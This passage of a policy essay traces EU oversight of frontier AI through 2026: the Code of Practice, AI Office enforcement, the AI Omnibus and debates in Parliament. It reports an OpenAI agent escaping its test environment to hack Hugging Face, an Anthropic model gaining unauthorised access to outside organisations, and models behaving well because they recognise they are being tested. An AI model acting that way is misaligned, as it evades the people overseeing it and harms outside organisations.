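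The company records all this in two documents. A Framework sets out its general method and its limits, and a Model Report shows how it applied them to a particular model. Signatories to the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) accept that they will often need to use methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

This is the most serious attempt so far to make the preparations that the words "if not prepared for" implied in 2016. An obvious weakness is that the company itself chooses the acceptable level of risk. Engineers can calculate the load at which a bridge will fail, but nobody can yet calculate the probability that people will lose control of a model, so two honest companies might test the same model and reach opposite conclusions. A model might also behave well because it has recognised that it is being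 tested. The Code pushes companies to look for such behaviour, but researchers haven't yet invented a method for detecting it.

Most of the leading Western developers signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to a summary by AI for Less Suffering. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. It must still comply with the Act, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* states that a provider that does not sign must "demonstrate compliance through other means".

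### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for a year. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand documents, evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026). When the Commission announced these powers, it said that providers of the most advanced models must address, among other things, "loss of human control", according to *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (Xinhua, 2026).

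These powers remained in place when the EU loosened other parts of the Act. The AI Omnibus, an amending law that came from the Commission's "digital omnibus" proposals to simplify its technology rules, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The requirements now apply from December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and from August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) reports that the Omnibus also bans, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

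The delay covers human oversight, which is one of the high-risk requirements, so a bank does not yet need a "stop" button on its loan program. But the developer of a frontier model already has to assess whether people could lose control of it. In 2021 the Commission had planned for human oversight of high-risk systems but not for loss of control of frontier models.

The AI Office used its powers quickly. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information to providers, with extra questions about Article 55 for those whose models carry systemic risk, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

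That summer an OpenAI agent had escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relies on Euronews, reports that the AI Office demanded information about these incidents after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". This is close to what Parliament had called essential in paragraph 3 of its resolution, but Virkkunen had an office that could investigate and a law that allowed fines.

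*KI-Angriffe* (2026), a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX, described the attacks as the work of AI systems that had got out of control. The attacks fell far short of the 2016 scenario, since the companies regained control and nobody's survival was in doubt. But they do show that developers can lose control of AI without the superhuman intelligence that Draft Recital I linked to that loss. These systems had not surpassed human intellectual capacity in any demanding sense, yet they did things their developers had not intended. The incidents also provided the kind of evidence that the Commission had lacked in 2021.

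It is less certain whether the law covers such incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. One likely difficulty is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and an agent can escape during that stage. According to Recital 110, systemic risks can arise "along the entire lifecycle of the model", which supports a broad reading. But if a court found the definition clear, the recital could not change it.

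In November the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the two companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. As of early December 2026, it does not seem to have fined a provider or ordered a model off the market under these rules.

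It may not have the staff to do much more. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, Stuart Russell and other signatories complained that the most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to check those claims and, if the answers were unsatisfactory, to evaluate models, impose fines and remove models from the market.

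### The politics of autumn 2026

Von der Leyen returned to the subject in her speech to Parliament on 16 September 2026. She warned about AI models that improve themselves and said that the heads of the most advanced companies wanted to slow down work on them. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) quotes her as saying, "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too." She promised to bring the leading laboratories together to discuss how Europe could help them "pace the frontier".

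Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had coined the phrase in an essay four days earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute objected that von der Leyen had copied Amodei's rhetoric "almost wholesale". Von der Leyen had also relied on a warning from people in the industry in 2023. Relying on the industry gave her claims some authority, since companies rarely ask to be slowed down, but it left the Commission dependent on the firms it regulates for its view of the danger.

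Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute welcomed her directness but told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still had no clear red lines and no credible answer to what it would do "if a system cannot be shown to remain under meaningful human control". In 2019, Metzinger had wanted the expert group to rule out such systems. The AI Act bans several practices but does not ban building an AI that nobody can control. The AI Office could restrict such a model under its general powers, but it would have to judge each case with very little guidance from the law.

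Parliament does not seem to have voted on superintelligence specifically. It came closest on 12 November 2026, when it adopted a resolution on AI and European institutions by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. According to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026), members called for an international agreement, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, on technologies with implications for global security and society. Most of the resolution, which is non-binding like that of 2017, concerned elections, public administration and fundamental rights.

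*European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) describes a debate three weeks earlier in which members had been more outspoken. Several compared the risks of AI to those of nuclear weapons. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, proposed a "strategic AI restraint treaty" that would include the United States and China, and cited reports of agents escaping from their test environments. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative who had helped steer the Omnibus through Parliament, replied that those who wanted more regulation were living on a "different planet" while European developers fell behind.

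Axel Voss, from the same political group as Kokalari, asked for international inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, with compulsory testing before AI systems go on sale. Four years earlier he had been rapporteur for the report that called superintelligence speculative. He may not have changed his mind about that, since testing, inspections and incident reports are useful against systems that break out of a test environment even if AI never becomes more intelligent than people.
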